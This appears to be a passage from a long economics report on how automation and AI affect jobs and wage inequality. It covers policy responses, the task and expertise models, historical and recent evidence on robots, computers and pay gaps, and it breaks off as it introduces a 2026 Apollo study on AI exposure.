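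**Wage insurance** pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. One American scheme for older workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. A packer whose pay fell from $20 to $12 an hour would receive another $4 an hour. This makes people more willing to accept low pay, but it doesn't help a packer whose work is worth $9 an hour where the legal minimum is $12. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits. Studies in Canada and Germany found less benefit.

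**Shorter hours** could spread the remaining work across all 1,000 packers. The 700 who kept their jobs each work 40 hours a week, or 28,000 hours in total, which would give all 1,000 packers 28 hours each. At $12 an hour, weekly pay would fall from $480 to $336. If the law kept weekly pay at $480, an hour of work would cost employers more than $17, and they would cut more jobs.

Something similar happened in France, which cut the working week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982 while largely protecting monthly pay. The economists Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz found that workers whose hours the law reduced became more likely to lose their jobs. Temporary schemes in which the state makes up part of the lost pay have worked better in recessions. None of this helps once machines can do all the packing, because no hours are left to share.

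**Retraining** works best when it leads to a particular job. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter courses that employers help to run. Lichtenberg reports that at an Anthropic press briefing in May, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said American aid for workers displaced by the NAFTA trade agreement failed because it was too hard to get. Better-designed programmes would help while there are still many jobs that AI can't do. Under robotic supremacy, people could retrain only for work that customers want a person to do, or for jobs that pay no more than a machine costs.

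Anthropic would also support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10 percent, as long as they applied to every company. Otherwise, a firm that held back would lose business to those that didn't. Slower displacement gives people time to find jobs, but it can't create jobs if the demand for labour has fallen permanently. Anthropic warns that in such an economy, some measures that help during a temporary shock could do harm by tying people's incomes more closely to employment.

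## How competition for the remaining tasks widens pay gaps

The argument's fourth premise is that workers who lose their tasks to machines compete for the tasks people still do, which lowers pay for those tasks. This can happen even if every displaced worker finds a new job, as long as employers will hire the additional workers only at lower pay.

### Fifty clerks and 50 carers

Suppose a town has 50 clerks and 50 carers, who each earn $20 an hour. Machines take over most of the clerical work, and 40 of the clerks become carers. The other ten stay to supervise the machines at an assumed wage of $40 an hour. The town now has 90 carers, 1.8 times as many as before.

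How far carers' pay falls depends on the elasticity of demand for them. With an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent fall in pay leads customers to hire about 2 percent more carers. All 90 find work when pay falls from $20 to about $14.90 an hour ($20 divided by the square root of 90/50, or 1.8). Nobody is unemployed, but the highest wage in town is now 2.7 times the lowest. The original 50 carers have lost a quarter of their pay, although machines do none of their work.

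If customers respond less to lower pay, it has to fall further before they hire everyone.

| Elasticity of demand for carers | Carers' hourly pay | Supervisors' pay as a multiple of carers' |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $17.27 | 2.3 |
| 2 | $14.91 | 2.7 |
| 1 | $11.11 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | $6.17 | 6.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, carers' pay drops below the $8 an hour that the office cleaner in earlier examples needed to live on. Many carers would then probably give up work, becoming jobless rather than low-paid.

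Carers would still earn $20 an hour if demand for care rose by 80 percent, so that customers wanted 90 carers at the old wage instead of 50. Automation could pay for part of that increase, because it cuts the clerical payroll from $1,000 to $400 an hour. But even if the machines cost nothing to run and customers spent the whole $600 saving on care, total spending on care would be $1,600 an hour, or $17.78 for each of the 90 carers. The rest of the demand would have to come from elsewhere, such as an ageing population or growth in other industries.

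Displaced workers push down pay only when they arrive faster than demand for the remaining work grows. If demand for care grows by 3 percent a year, it takes 20 years to rise by 80 percent. Forty clerks could move into care at a matching pace over those 20 years without lowering anyone's pay, but they would lower it if they all arrived in the same year. This is one way to reconcile the premise with Noah Smith's evidence that the median American's income rose for decades while machines took over old work.

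### The task model

Economists often analyse such cases with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed from earlier work. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out a recent version. The model divides production into tasks, such as designing a smartphone, producing its chips, assembling the parts, and advertising and selling the phone. Firms give each task to whichever group of workers, or whichever machine, can do it most cheaply. A group's pay depends on how much the economy produces and on the share of tasks the group performs.

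Automation therefore lowers a group's pay through the displacement effect and raises it through the productivity effect, both described earlier. In the simplest version of the model, displaced workers can't take over other groups' tasks. For small changes, the percentage change in a group's pay is then

(percentage growth in output − percentage of its tasks lost) ÷ λ,

where λ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another.

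Suppose a group that receives a tenth of all wages loses 5 percent of its tasks to machines that cost about a third less. If λ is 0.5, the model implies that output rises by 0.6 percent. The group's pay falls by 8.8 percent, everyone else's rises by 1.2 percent, and average pay goes up slightly.

If the machines cost a sixteenth as much as the workers, output rises by nearly 0.9 percent. The displaced group's pay still falls by 8.25 percent, while everyone else's rises by 1.75 percent. Average pay rises by more than before, but the gap between the two groups widens by the same 10 percentage points.

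This qualifies a hopeful argument in AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) that workers should want AI to be vastly better than people at whatever it takes over. When machines do something very cheaply, customers have more to spend on the tasks machines do badly. For example, corn costs about 10 cents a pound at the farm, while corn chips cost about $4 a pound. Much of the difference pays for work such as driving lorries and stocking shelves.

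The task model supports this argument for average pay. Machines that are only slightly cheaper than workers, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation, displace people without making the economy much richer. But in the simple version of the model, better machines raise everyone's pay by the same percentage, so they don't close the pay gap that displacement opened.

In the fuller version, displaced workers can compete for other groups' tasks. This reduces their own losses but spreads them to people whose work no machine can do. The town's carers lose pay this way, and if some of them then look for cleaning jobs, cleaners' pay falls too. Acemoglu and colleagues call these "ripple effects", which are strongest between groups that can easily do each other's work.

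Whether the losses appear as lower pay or fewer jobs depends partly on the country. In *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Acemoglu expects AI to affect American workers more through pay than through employment, because people there change jobs often and have a relatively weak safety net. One economist whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite argues that France's high minimum wage and rigid pay structure have contained wage inequality but widened the employment gap between more and less educated people.

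The creation of new tasks is the main force that offsets this competition. X-ray machines led to radiology, for example, and smartphones with GPS made ride-hailing and delivery jobs possible. If the town came to need 40 people to teach families how to use medical equipment at home, and the former clerks could do it, the number of carers would stay at 50 and their pay at $20. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, estimate that over the preceding three decades new tasks restored less demand for American workers than they had before, while automation displaced them faster.

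A better tool for an existing task protects workers much less reliably. Suppose the original 50 carers get a lifting device that lets each of them do 20 percent more work an hour. If the elasticity of demand for care is 0.5, the price of care must fall by 31 percent for customers to buy the extra care, and carers' pay drops from $20 to $16.67 an hour. So even if an AI company keeps its promise to "augment" workers instead of replacing them, their pay may not rise.

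### Why the other workers can't take the better job

The town's 90 carers would all rather supervise machines for $40. If anyone could do that job, carers would move into it until both jobs paid the same. With an elasticity of 2 for supervisors as well, about 44 people would supervise, 56 would care, and everyone would earn about $19. Automation leaves a lasting pay gap in this example only because most people can't do the better-paid job.

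Autor and Thompson (2025) model this barrier in *Expertise*. In their model, workers can do any job that requires no more expertise than they have, so an accountant can stack shelves but most shelf stackers can't prepare accounts. Displaced workers therefore compete mostly for jobs that require less expertise than their old ones. Autor and Thompson note that this fits earlier estimates by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which workers displaced from routine jobs mainly lowered the pay of less educated people.

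To hold a job in the model, a worker must also be able to do every task in it that machines haven't taken over. Automating part of a job can therefore raise or lower its pay. If machines take over the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the expert ones, so fewer people qualify and pay rises. If machines take over the expert tasks, almost anyone can do the rest, so more people enter the job and pay falls.

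Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States illustrate the difference. Both did a lot of routine work that computers could take over. Software took over much of the accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them to solve problems and reconcile complicated accounts. Scanners and stock systems took over the inventory clerks' tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and left them mostly counting and stacking.

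| Occupation | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' inflation-adjusted pay rose by 39 percent while their number fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks' inflation-adjusted pay fell by 13 percent while their number rose by 175 percent. Inventory clerks earned 9 percent more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 accounting clerks earned 46 percent more than inventory clerks.

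To see if this was typical, Autor and Thompson studied 303 occupations. They measured expertise from the wording of official task descriptions, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use uncommon words specific to a field. They then compared descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18 percent. Its employment fell, as the model predicts.

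The result for pay is more convincing than the explanation for the fall in employment. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because software met all the demand for their work, not because too few people qualified. Part of the rise in pay could also come from the lowest-paid clerks leaving, which raises the average even if nobody gets a raise. Whatever the explanation, the loss of half a million jobs meant that many people who might have become accounting clerks had to find other work.

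The same task can be expert work in one job and a minor chore in another. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson apply this to software. Writing routine code takes senior engineers away from designing systems, so AI that does it probably raises their pay. For junior engineers, writing code is the main skill they offer, so it lowers the pay they can expect. It may also bring in people who know what they want to build but can't program. AI could therefore widen the pay gap within a profession.

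This could also cut off the supply of senior engineers, who first have to gain experience. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, courses and similar schemes to replace some of the training that junior jobs provide. But some of these schemes are unpaid and others charge fees, which would favour people whose families can support them.

Automation's effect on a job can also reverse over time. Amazon's systems first removed much of the thinking from warehouse work, which made the jobs easy to enter. Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million of these jobs with robots, and those that remain may become scarcer but more technical and better paid. People who lose the simpler jobs would then have to look for work elsewhere.

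### When pay gaps would narrow

AI could narrow pay gaps by replacing highly paid expertise. If it took over the expert part of supervising the town's machines, carers could move into that job, and pay in both jobs would converge on about $19 an hour. Supervisors would lose more than half their pay, while carers would earn about $4 an hour more.

Autor and Thompson think something similar could happen in medicine. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors' pay may fall, while nurse practitioners and physician assistants could take on work that only doctors do now and earn more. Patients in rural areas with few specialists could also benefit. Trials in which AI helps novices most also suggest that the pay gap could narrow. But this would happen only if the law let nurses do the work, and Autor and Thompson expect doctors' organisations to resist.

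The pay gap between office and manual workers could also narrow if manual labour stays scarce. Desk work will probably be automated years before most physical work, so electricians and nurses could benefit from a richer economy while accountants lose out. AI Frontiers' argument is strongest here, since patients would still need people to insert drips and change sheets even if a diagnosis cost almost nothing.

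The benefit to manual workers depends on how many office workers can join them. Suppose only ten of the town's 40 displaced clerks can become carers, and demand for care rises by 50 percent. The town then has 60 carers, who earn about $22.40 an hour, more than before the machines came. But the other 30 clerks must compete for other office work or go without a job. Licences and physical demands that protect manual workers' pay would therefore worsen office workers' losses, and this protection would end once robots could do manual work well enough.

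Gaps would also narrow if new tasks suited less educated workers, but American experience isn't encouraging. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, automation took 19 percent of the average worker's share of tasks between 1980 and 2016, and new tasks added 22 percent. However, workers without a college degree typically lost 20 to 30 percent, while new tasks went disproportionately to the more educated. These estimates use new job titles to measure new tasks, so they could miss changes within existing jobs. They still show that new work can be plentiful on average even as it widens the gap.

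Autor and Thompson note that factory workers displaced by automation rarely became programmers. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that didn't exist in 1940. New work on that scale can employ the next generation without helping a 50-year-old whose skills have lost their value.

Retraining could help some displaced workers. Spence (2022), in *Automation, Augmentation, Value Creation & the Distribution of Income & Wealth*, describes how they first look for jobs that match their skills, then settle for work that needs fewer skills or that they can learn quickly. By then incomes have become more unequal, but unemployment hasn't necessarily risen much. Later, some people train for better-paid work. This holds down pay at the top by adding skilled workers, and raises pay at the bottom because fewer people compete for those jobs.

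If ten of the town's 90 carers learned to supervise machines, supervisors' pay would fall from $40 to about $28 an hour and carers' pay would rise from $14.90 to $15.80. The highest wage would then be 1.8 times the lowest instead of 2.7 times. The ten who retrained would nearly double their pay, but the remaining carers would gain only 90 cents an hour.

Spence warns that inequality makes retraining harder, because people need savings or public support to study. He also finds no evidence that the earlier wave of computer automation affected inequality only temporarily. Many people learned new skills, but income still shifted towards those who already earned more.

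### Pay gaps once machines can do everything

The models in this section mostly assume that people still have some tasks to themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers keeps some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do. Autor and Thompson assume that machines never take over generic tasks such as greeting customers or packing light boxes. Robotic supremacy violates both assumptions, so even if pay gaps widen during automation, they may not be wider once machines can do every task more cheaply.

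In Autor and Thompson's model, machines take over the least expert tasks first, then increasingly expert ones. Once machines can do all the expert tasks in an occupation, its pay falls to the common wage for jobs that anyone can do. More and more people earn this wage, while the remaining experts earn more. If machines took over every expert task, the pay gap between the two groups would disappear.

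Something similar could happen in the town. Suppose machines can eventually do both supervision and care work, and replacing an hour of anyone's work costs $6.

| Stage | Highest hourly pay | Lowest hourly pay | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | $20 | $20 | $2,000 |
| Machines do most clerical work | $40 | $14.90 | $1,742 |
| Machines can do everything | $6 | $6 | $600 |

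Berg and colleagues find a similar contrast. If robots replace only low-skilled workers, skilled pay rises by 56 to 157 percent in the long run and low-skilled pay falls by 26 to 56 percent, so the ratio of skilled to low-skilled pay at least doubles. If robots are perfect substitutes for all workers, skilled workers lose this advantage and labour's share of income approaches zero.

Full automation wouldn't necessarily make pay equal. In Restrepo's model, pay depends on the compute needed to replace each person. If a machine needs 30 minutes to match an hour of a surgeon's work but only 10 minutes to match an hour of a cleaner's, the surgeon still earns three times as much. Work that customers want a person to do could create large gaps too. A famous singer might earn a fortune while most people earned no more than it cost to run a machine.

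Even if pay became more equal, the gap between workers and owners could be enormous. According to AI Frontiers, owners would receive nearly all the income under full automation, although cheap goods might still allow workers to live well. If the town's output were worth $10,000 an hour at the last stage, its 100 workers would share 6 percent of it. Wage statistics would show no inequality, because they leave out the 94 percent that goes to owners.

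## What automation did to jobs and pay before generative AI

The record since the Industrial Revolution mostly fits the view that automation threatens equality more than employment. Machines generally appear to have widened income gaps without leaving large numbers of people permanently out of work, though economists disagree about how much of the inequality machines caused. In the United States, however, robots reduced employment as well as pay.

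### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

Output per British worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 percent, as the economic historian Robert Allen reported in *Engels' pause* (2009). He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

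Allen's explanation is that new technology made capital more valuable before investors had built enough of it. The return on capital rose from about 10 percent a year in the late 18th century to more than 20 percent by the mid-19th. This didn't meet Simon's condition for workers to gain, which is that capital doesn't become more expensive. Owners reinvested part of their profits, and once the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, wages began to keep pace with output. This happened because the new factories needed workers, whereas fully automated factories would not.

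Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Population growth had also tripled, to more than 1 percent a year. Crafts (*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, 2020) estimates that in earlier times this population growth would have cut wages by about 25 percent, so he considers even a small rise in wages a good result.

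Crafts also doubts that wages lagged as far behind as Allen thought. Estimates of wage growth by Charles Feinstein, by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, and by Gregory Clark differ widely.

| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Real wages (Feinstein) | 12% |
| Real wages (Feinstein's pay data, Allen's price index) | 18% |
| Real wages (Humphries and Weisdorf) | 35% |
| Real wages (Clark) | 46.5% |
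| Output per worker (Allen's figure) | 46% |
| Output per worker (newer data) | 38% |

Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the higher wage estimates. He keeps the pay data that Allen used, but measures pay against the prices of everything Britain produced instead of the prices of what workers bought. A weaver spent wages on food and rent, while the weaver's employer sold cloth, which was becoming much cheaper. The same wage could therefore be worth more and more cloth while buying only a little more bread. By Crafts's measure, wages rose by 65 percent between 1780 and 1850, and output per worker by 54 percent. On these figures, workers' share of national income changed little, and profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

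Allen and Crafts agree that workers' living standards improved slowly for decades, although Clark's figures suggest otherwise. Allen and Crafts disagree about whether owners gained at workers' expense, so the Industrial Revolution is weak evidence for that part of the argument. Averages also don't show what happened to people who competed directly with machines. Many hand-loom weavers kept weaving for years while power looms drove down their pay.

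### Unemployment scares in the 20th century

Around 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that automation would bring "technological unemployment". American unemployment reached about 25 percent in 1933, but mainly because spending had collapsed. By 1944, wartime demand had brought it down to just over 1 percent, even though machines had kept improving.

In 1964, a group of academics and activists called the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution warned President Lyndon Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. Two years later, a government commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.5 percent in 1969. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief still doubted that new industries could employ everyone who wanted a job. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) points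 out that neither Keynes's prediction of technological unemployment nor Leontief's prediction has come true.

This is good evidence that rapid automation doesn't have to cause mass unemployment. It is weaker evidence about robotic supremacy, because earlier machines left many tasks that only people could do. A 1960s computer could process a payroll, but it couldn't drive a delivery van or answer a customer's letter.

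### What industrial robots did

Industrial robots allow a more precise test, because economists can compare places that gained many robots with places that gained few. These are machines that need no human operator and that engineers can reprogram for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. Their number in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007.

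Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 American "commuting zones", areas within which most people both live and work. They had no count of the robots in each zone, so they estimated it from local industries. For example, if carmakers nationwide add 50 robots for every 1,000 of their workers, a zone where carmakers employ 20 percent of workers gains an estimated 10 robots per 1,000 workers, and a zone where they employ 2 percent gains one. Because problems specific to American industries might affect both robot purchases and jobs, they used the spread of robots in European countries that were further ahead in adopting them to isolate the effect of better technology.

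The United States gained about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. In a local area with that increase, the share of people in work fell by 0.39 percentage points and wages fell by 0.77 percent, compared with an area without robots. The estimated national effects are about half as large, at 0.2 percentage points and 0.42 percent, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and higher profits. These estimates are less certain because they depend on a model of trade between areas.

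By the national estimate, each robot eliminated 3.3 jobs. The country added at least 120,000 robots over 14 years, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs in a workforce of more than 120 million. Someone earning $50,000 a year lost about $210. These effects were small for the country as a whole but much larger in towns with many car factories, where shops and builders also lost business.

Several checks support the result. The zones that later gained the most robots weren't already doing worse between 1970 and 1990, and allowing for Chinese imports makes little difference. Investment in computers and other equipment had no similar effect, and if anything went along with more jobs and higher pay. The main weakness is that the local share of jobs in carmaking explains two thirds of the differences in exposure to robots between zones, so anything else that hurt car towns in those years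 could distort the estimates. Acemoglu and Restrepo found similar effects from robots in other industries, but those estimates are less precise.

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, yet *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found no overall loss of jobs there. The study applied a similar method to 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014. Employment grew by about 0.16 percentage points more in areas at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in areas at the 25th. This difference, roughly 100 jobs in an average area, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

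German factories did cut jobs. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that each robot destroyed two manufacturing jobs. But service companies, particularly those that sell to other businesses, created enough jobs to make up for the loss. Young people were affected most, as many who would once have started work in a factory started in services instead. More of them also went to university, so they may not have been worse off in the long run.

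As German factories automated, workers already there became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. Those who had to leave typically earned less afterwards and didn't easily recover. Average earnings therefore hardly changed, but a large gap opened between people who had recently done similar work. Managers and technical scientists also gained while machine operators lost. The effects on graduates and non-graduates were similar, so comparing workers only by education would miss most of this inequality.

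Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. In *Robots at Work* (2018), they estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, which raised productivity by about 5 percent over the whole period. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it shrank. Their earlier summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (World Economic Forum, 2015), adds that wages rose on average and that middle-skilled workers' share of employment also fell somewhat.

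The international and German results fit "inequality, not unemployment" well, but the American result fits less well because jobs and pay both fell. The American result covers everyone without a job, including people who weren't looking for work, so the official unemployment rate could have missed much of the job loss.

### Computers and middle-paid jobs

Robots mostly replaced factory workers, but computers also affected office jobs. Computers were good at routine tasks that follow explicit rules, such as filing and bookkeeping, and many of the people who did those tasks earned mid-range wages. Computers lacked the judgement that managers needed and the dexterity that cleaners needed. Employment therefore grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, which economists call job polarisation.

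*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2014) covers 16 western European countries. Between 1993 and 2010, middle-paid occupations' share of employment fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share of the best-paid occupations rose by 5.6 points and that of the worst-paid by 3.7. This is roughly what the argument's fourth premise predicts, since people who would once have become clerks have to compete for other work, some of it poorly paid.

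Between 1979 and 2025, wages grew more slowly for low-paid Americans than for high-paid ones. The real hourly wage at the 10th percentile, which a tenth of workers earn less than, grew by 0.5 percent a year, or about 26 percent over the 46 years. At the 90th percentile, it grew by 1.1 percent a year, or about 65 percent in total. The 10th-percentile wage didn't reliably exceed its 1979 level until 2015, according to the Coalition on Human Needs' *Low-wage workers faced worsening affordability in 2025 as wage growth stalled*, which republishes an analysis by the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that receives some of its funding from unions.

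Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) attributes 50 to 70 percent of the change in the American wage structure between 1980 and 2016 to automation. They divided workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, ethnicity and whether they were born abroad. They estimated how many tasks each group had lost based on the routine jobs its members held in 1980 and how much workers' share of income later fell in the industries that employed them.

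The groups that lost the most tasks fell furthest behind in pay. By these estimates, automation lowered the real wages of men without a high-school degree by 8.8 percent and those of women without one by 2.3 percent.

The "wage structure" in this estimate means the pay differences between groups. It leaves out differences within groups, such as the gap between two male graduates of the same age and background, which make up a large part of inequality. The estimate also measures lost tasks indirectly, through falls in workers' share of an industry's income. These falls can have other causes, such as the industry's largest companies gaining the power to charge more. Acemoglu and Restrepo reduce this problem by showing that the share fell most in industries that adopted more robots, software and specialised machinery, but they can't remove it.

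*Don't Blame the Robots* (Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt, 2013) argues that polarisation can't explain much of the rise in inequality. Middle-paid occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, long before pay gaps widened, and most of the later widening happened within occupations. This is a strong objection to the simple claim that inequality rose because middle-paid workers such as clerks moved into low-paid jobs such as cleaning, but a weaker one to automation as a cause, since robots in Germany widened pay gaps between people who had been doing similar jobs.

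### How far pay has lagged behind productivity

Many people judge whether workers have shared in the gains from technology by comparing growth in median pay with growth in productivity (output per hour). The size of the gap between the two depends heavily on how economists measure pay and inflation.

Suppose the value of an hour's output rises from $50 to $200 over 40 years, while the prices of what workers produce rise 2.5-fold. Productivity therefore grows by 60 percent. Consumer prices rise 2.8-fold, because rent and medical care rise in price faster than the machinery and software that companies sell each other.

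| Hourly pay | At the start | After 40 years | Prices used | Real growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | $20 | $64 | Consumer | 14% |
| Median wage plus benefits | $22 | $76.80 | Consumer | 25% |
| Median wage plus benefits | $22 | $76.80 | Output | 40% |
| Average wage plus benefits | $25 | $96 | Output | 54% |

The gap between pay and productivity is 46 percentage points using the first row, but only six using the last. Consumer prices are better for judging how well workers live, and output prices for judging whether employers pay them in line with what they produce. Crafts made the same distinction for the Industrial Revolution.

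Using average pay instead of median pay leaves out the gap between typical and highly paid workers, which is part of the inequality in question. A small gap between productivity and average pay can therefore show that workers as a whole have kept up, but not that most of them have.

In *Understanding the Historic Divergence Between Productivity and a Typical Worker's Pay* (2015), Josh Bivens and Lawrence Mishel of EPI found that American productivity grew by about 72 percent between 1973 and 2014, while median hourly pay, including benefits, grew by about 9 percent. They attributed over two thirds of the gap to inequality, both among workers and between workers and owners, and the rest to the difference between price indexes. Noah Smith's figure of a 50 percent rise in median income doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because income also rises when people work more hours or receive larger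 pensions.

### Trade, unions and employers' power

Machines were only one reason pay gaps widened. A 2016 study by Acemoglu, David Autor and others estimated that the United States lost 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports between 1999 and 2011. That is at least five times the estimate for industrial robots, though the periods and methods differ.

Unions also lost much of their influence. Among American men in the private sector, membership fell from 34 percent in 1973 to 8 percent in 2007. The sociologists Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld attributed between a fifth and a third of the growth in wage inequality over that period to this decline. Their estimate includes the effect on non-union employers, who used to match union pay partly to discourage their own staff from organising.

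Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 an hour from 1981 to 1990, while inflation reduced its real value by about 30 percent. That decision had little to do with computers, and it came when the lowest-paid workers were losing ground fastest.

In *Identifying the Policy Levers Generating Wage Suppression and Wage Inequality* (2021), Mishel and Bivens attribute more than half of the gap between productivity and median pay since 1979 to unnecessarily high unemployment, weaker unions and globalisation. They also blame employers' growing power over workers, including contracts that forbid staff from joining a competitor.

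The timing of the rise in wage inequality suggests that computers alone did not cause it. Garcia and Glasner (2026) find in *The Chart that Explains Work in America* that wage inequality since 1982 rose sharply only during two long periods of stagnant pay, from 1982 to 1996 and from the early 2000s to the mid-2010s. Unemployment was high on average in both. Companies invested heavily in computers during the boom between them, yet the median real wage grew by 2.6 percent a year, compared with 0.36 percent in the second stagnation.

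Automation may do most of its harm to workers in recessions. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that routine jobs in the United States disappeared mainly around recessions and didn't return afterwards. A company might buy software in a boom and dismiss the clerks only when sales fall. High unemployment and automation would then have widened pay gaps together.

The estimates for different causes overlap and don't have to add up to 100 percent. If an employer threatens to install robots unless staff accept a pay cut, and the union is too weak to refuse, both the robots and the weak union explain the lower pay. Automation was probably a major cause of the widening gaps between groups of American workers, but even if it explains 50 to 70 percent of the change, unions, trade and the minimum wage could explain more than the remainder.

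### Why countries with the same technology differ

German and American companies could buy much the same robots, so the technology alone can't explain why total employment suffered in the United States but not in Germany. Dauth and colleagues found that displacement was about half as large in Germany on average, and that it happened mainly in areas with weaker unions. Strong unions can press employers to retrain workers and move them within a plant instead of dismissing them. But areas with strong unions may differ in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that unions reduced displacement.

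Countries also adopt robots for different reasons. Robots spread faster in parts of Europe than in the United States, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute this largely to faster ageing in those European populations. A factory that can't replace its retiring welders can install robots without dismissing anybody, but one with plenty of applicants is more likely to use robots to cut its payroll.

Robots made German goods cheaper and so easier to sell abroad, which could also have helped. But when Dauth and colleagues allowed for trade with China and eastern Europe, their estimate of robots' effect on total employment barely changed.

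Middle-paid work also shrank across western Europe, including in countries such as France where pay inequality rose far less than in the United States. Governments therefore have some control over whether automation leads to low pay, joblessness or neither, at least while there is still plenty of work for people to do.

### The narrowing of American pay gaps after 2020

After the worst of the pandemic, American pay gaps narrowed quickly. *The Unexpected Compression* (Autor, Dube and McGrew, 2023) attributes this partly to stronger competition between employers for low-paid workers. Pay rose most for young people without a college degree who changed jobs. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay had grown since about 1980, and the narrowing reversed about a third of that growth, or about a quarter according to the April 2024 version of the paper.

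Suppose a café worker produces $18 of value an hour but earns $12, because finding another job is difficult. When nearby restaurants can't fill their vacancies, the worker can leave for a job paying $15, and the café has to match that to keep them. Pay rises by a quarter although neither the worker nor the technology has changed. The speed of the narrowing is therefore good evidence that employers had been able to hold down pay at the bottom. It also shows that a severe shortage of workers could outweigh automation's effect on pay gaps, but not that automation had stopped widening them.

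Part of the narrowing may reflect benefits that wage statistics leave out. *Unexpected Compression*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Autor, suggests that office workers may have received some of their compensation as flexible hours and working from home. Long COVID may also have contributed to the shortage of workers.

Low-paid workers kept most of these gains through November 2025, Dube finds in *The Wage Compression that Persisted*. The narrowing of the pay gap looks larger after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education and sex. But pay at the bottom stopped growing, as EPI's original analysis of low-wage workers in 2025 also found.

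| Position on the pay scale | Real wage growth per year, 2019–2024 | Real wage growth, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.4% | −0.3% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 90th percentile | 1.1% | 0.4% |

On these figures, pay at the 10th percentile rose about 6.6 percent relative to pay at the 90th over five years, then fell 0.7 percent relative to it in 2025, reversing about a tenth of the gain. At that pace, the rest of the gain would disappear in roughly another nine years.

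Workers had also lost much of their ability to raise their pay by changing jobs. Fortune (2025) reports that the typical raise for people who changed jobs fell from 20 percent in 2022 to 7 percent in July 2025. For a few months that year, their pay grew no faster than that of people who stayed. By August 2026, it was growing faster again, at 5.0 percent compared with 3.6 percent for those who stayed, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Wage Growth Tracker* (2026).

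Prices rose faster than average pay in 2026. Real average hourly earnings fell 0.7 percent in the year to September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Real average hourly earnings decreased 0.7 percent*. Chinn (2026) compared five price indexes in *Inflation Adjusted Average Hourly Earnings below February 2026 Levels* and found that real hourly pay for workers below management level was lower in the summer than in February on all of them. With housing costs left out, it was down 1.4 percent. Real weekly earnings also fell in the third quarter, both overall and for high-school graduates (Chinn 2026, *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3*).

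Garcia and Glasner point out that real pay fell even though unemployment stayed low, so a tight labour market doesn't guarantee rising wages. Averages can't show whether the lowest-paid workers lost more than others in 2026, but Dube expects their gains to be the most vulnerable if unemployment rises and hiring slows.

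## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

The evidence that AI has lowered pay is weak, but there are clearer signs that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do. Economists have begun to ask whether AI is holding down wages without destroying many jobs, because real pay in the United States fell in 2026 while unemployment stayed low. If it is, that would fit the view that inequality deserves more worry than mass unemployment.

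### The Apollo study

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) makes the best-known case that AI is already reducing wages. Edlich and Slok both work for Apollo Global Management, a large investment company. They studied 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured each one's AI exposure by the share of its tasks that people do with Anthropic's model Claude. They call an occupation highly exposed if people use Claude for at least half of its tasks.

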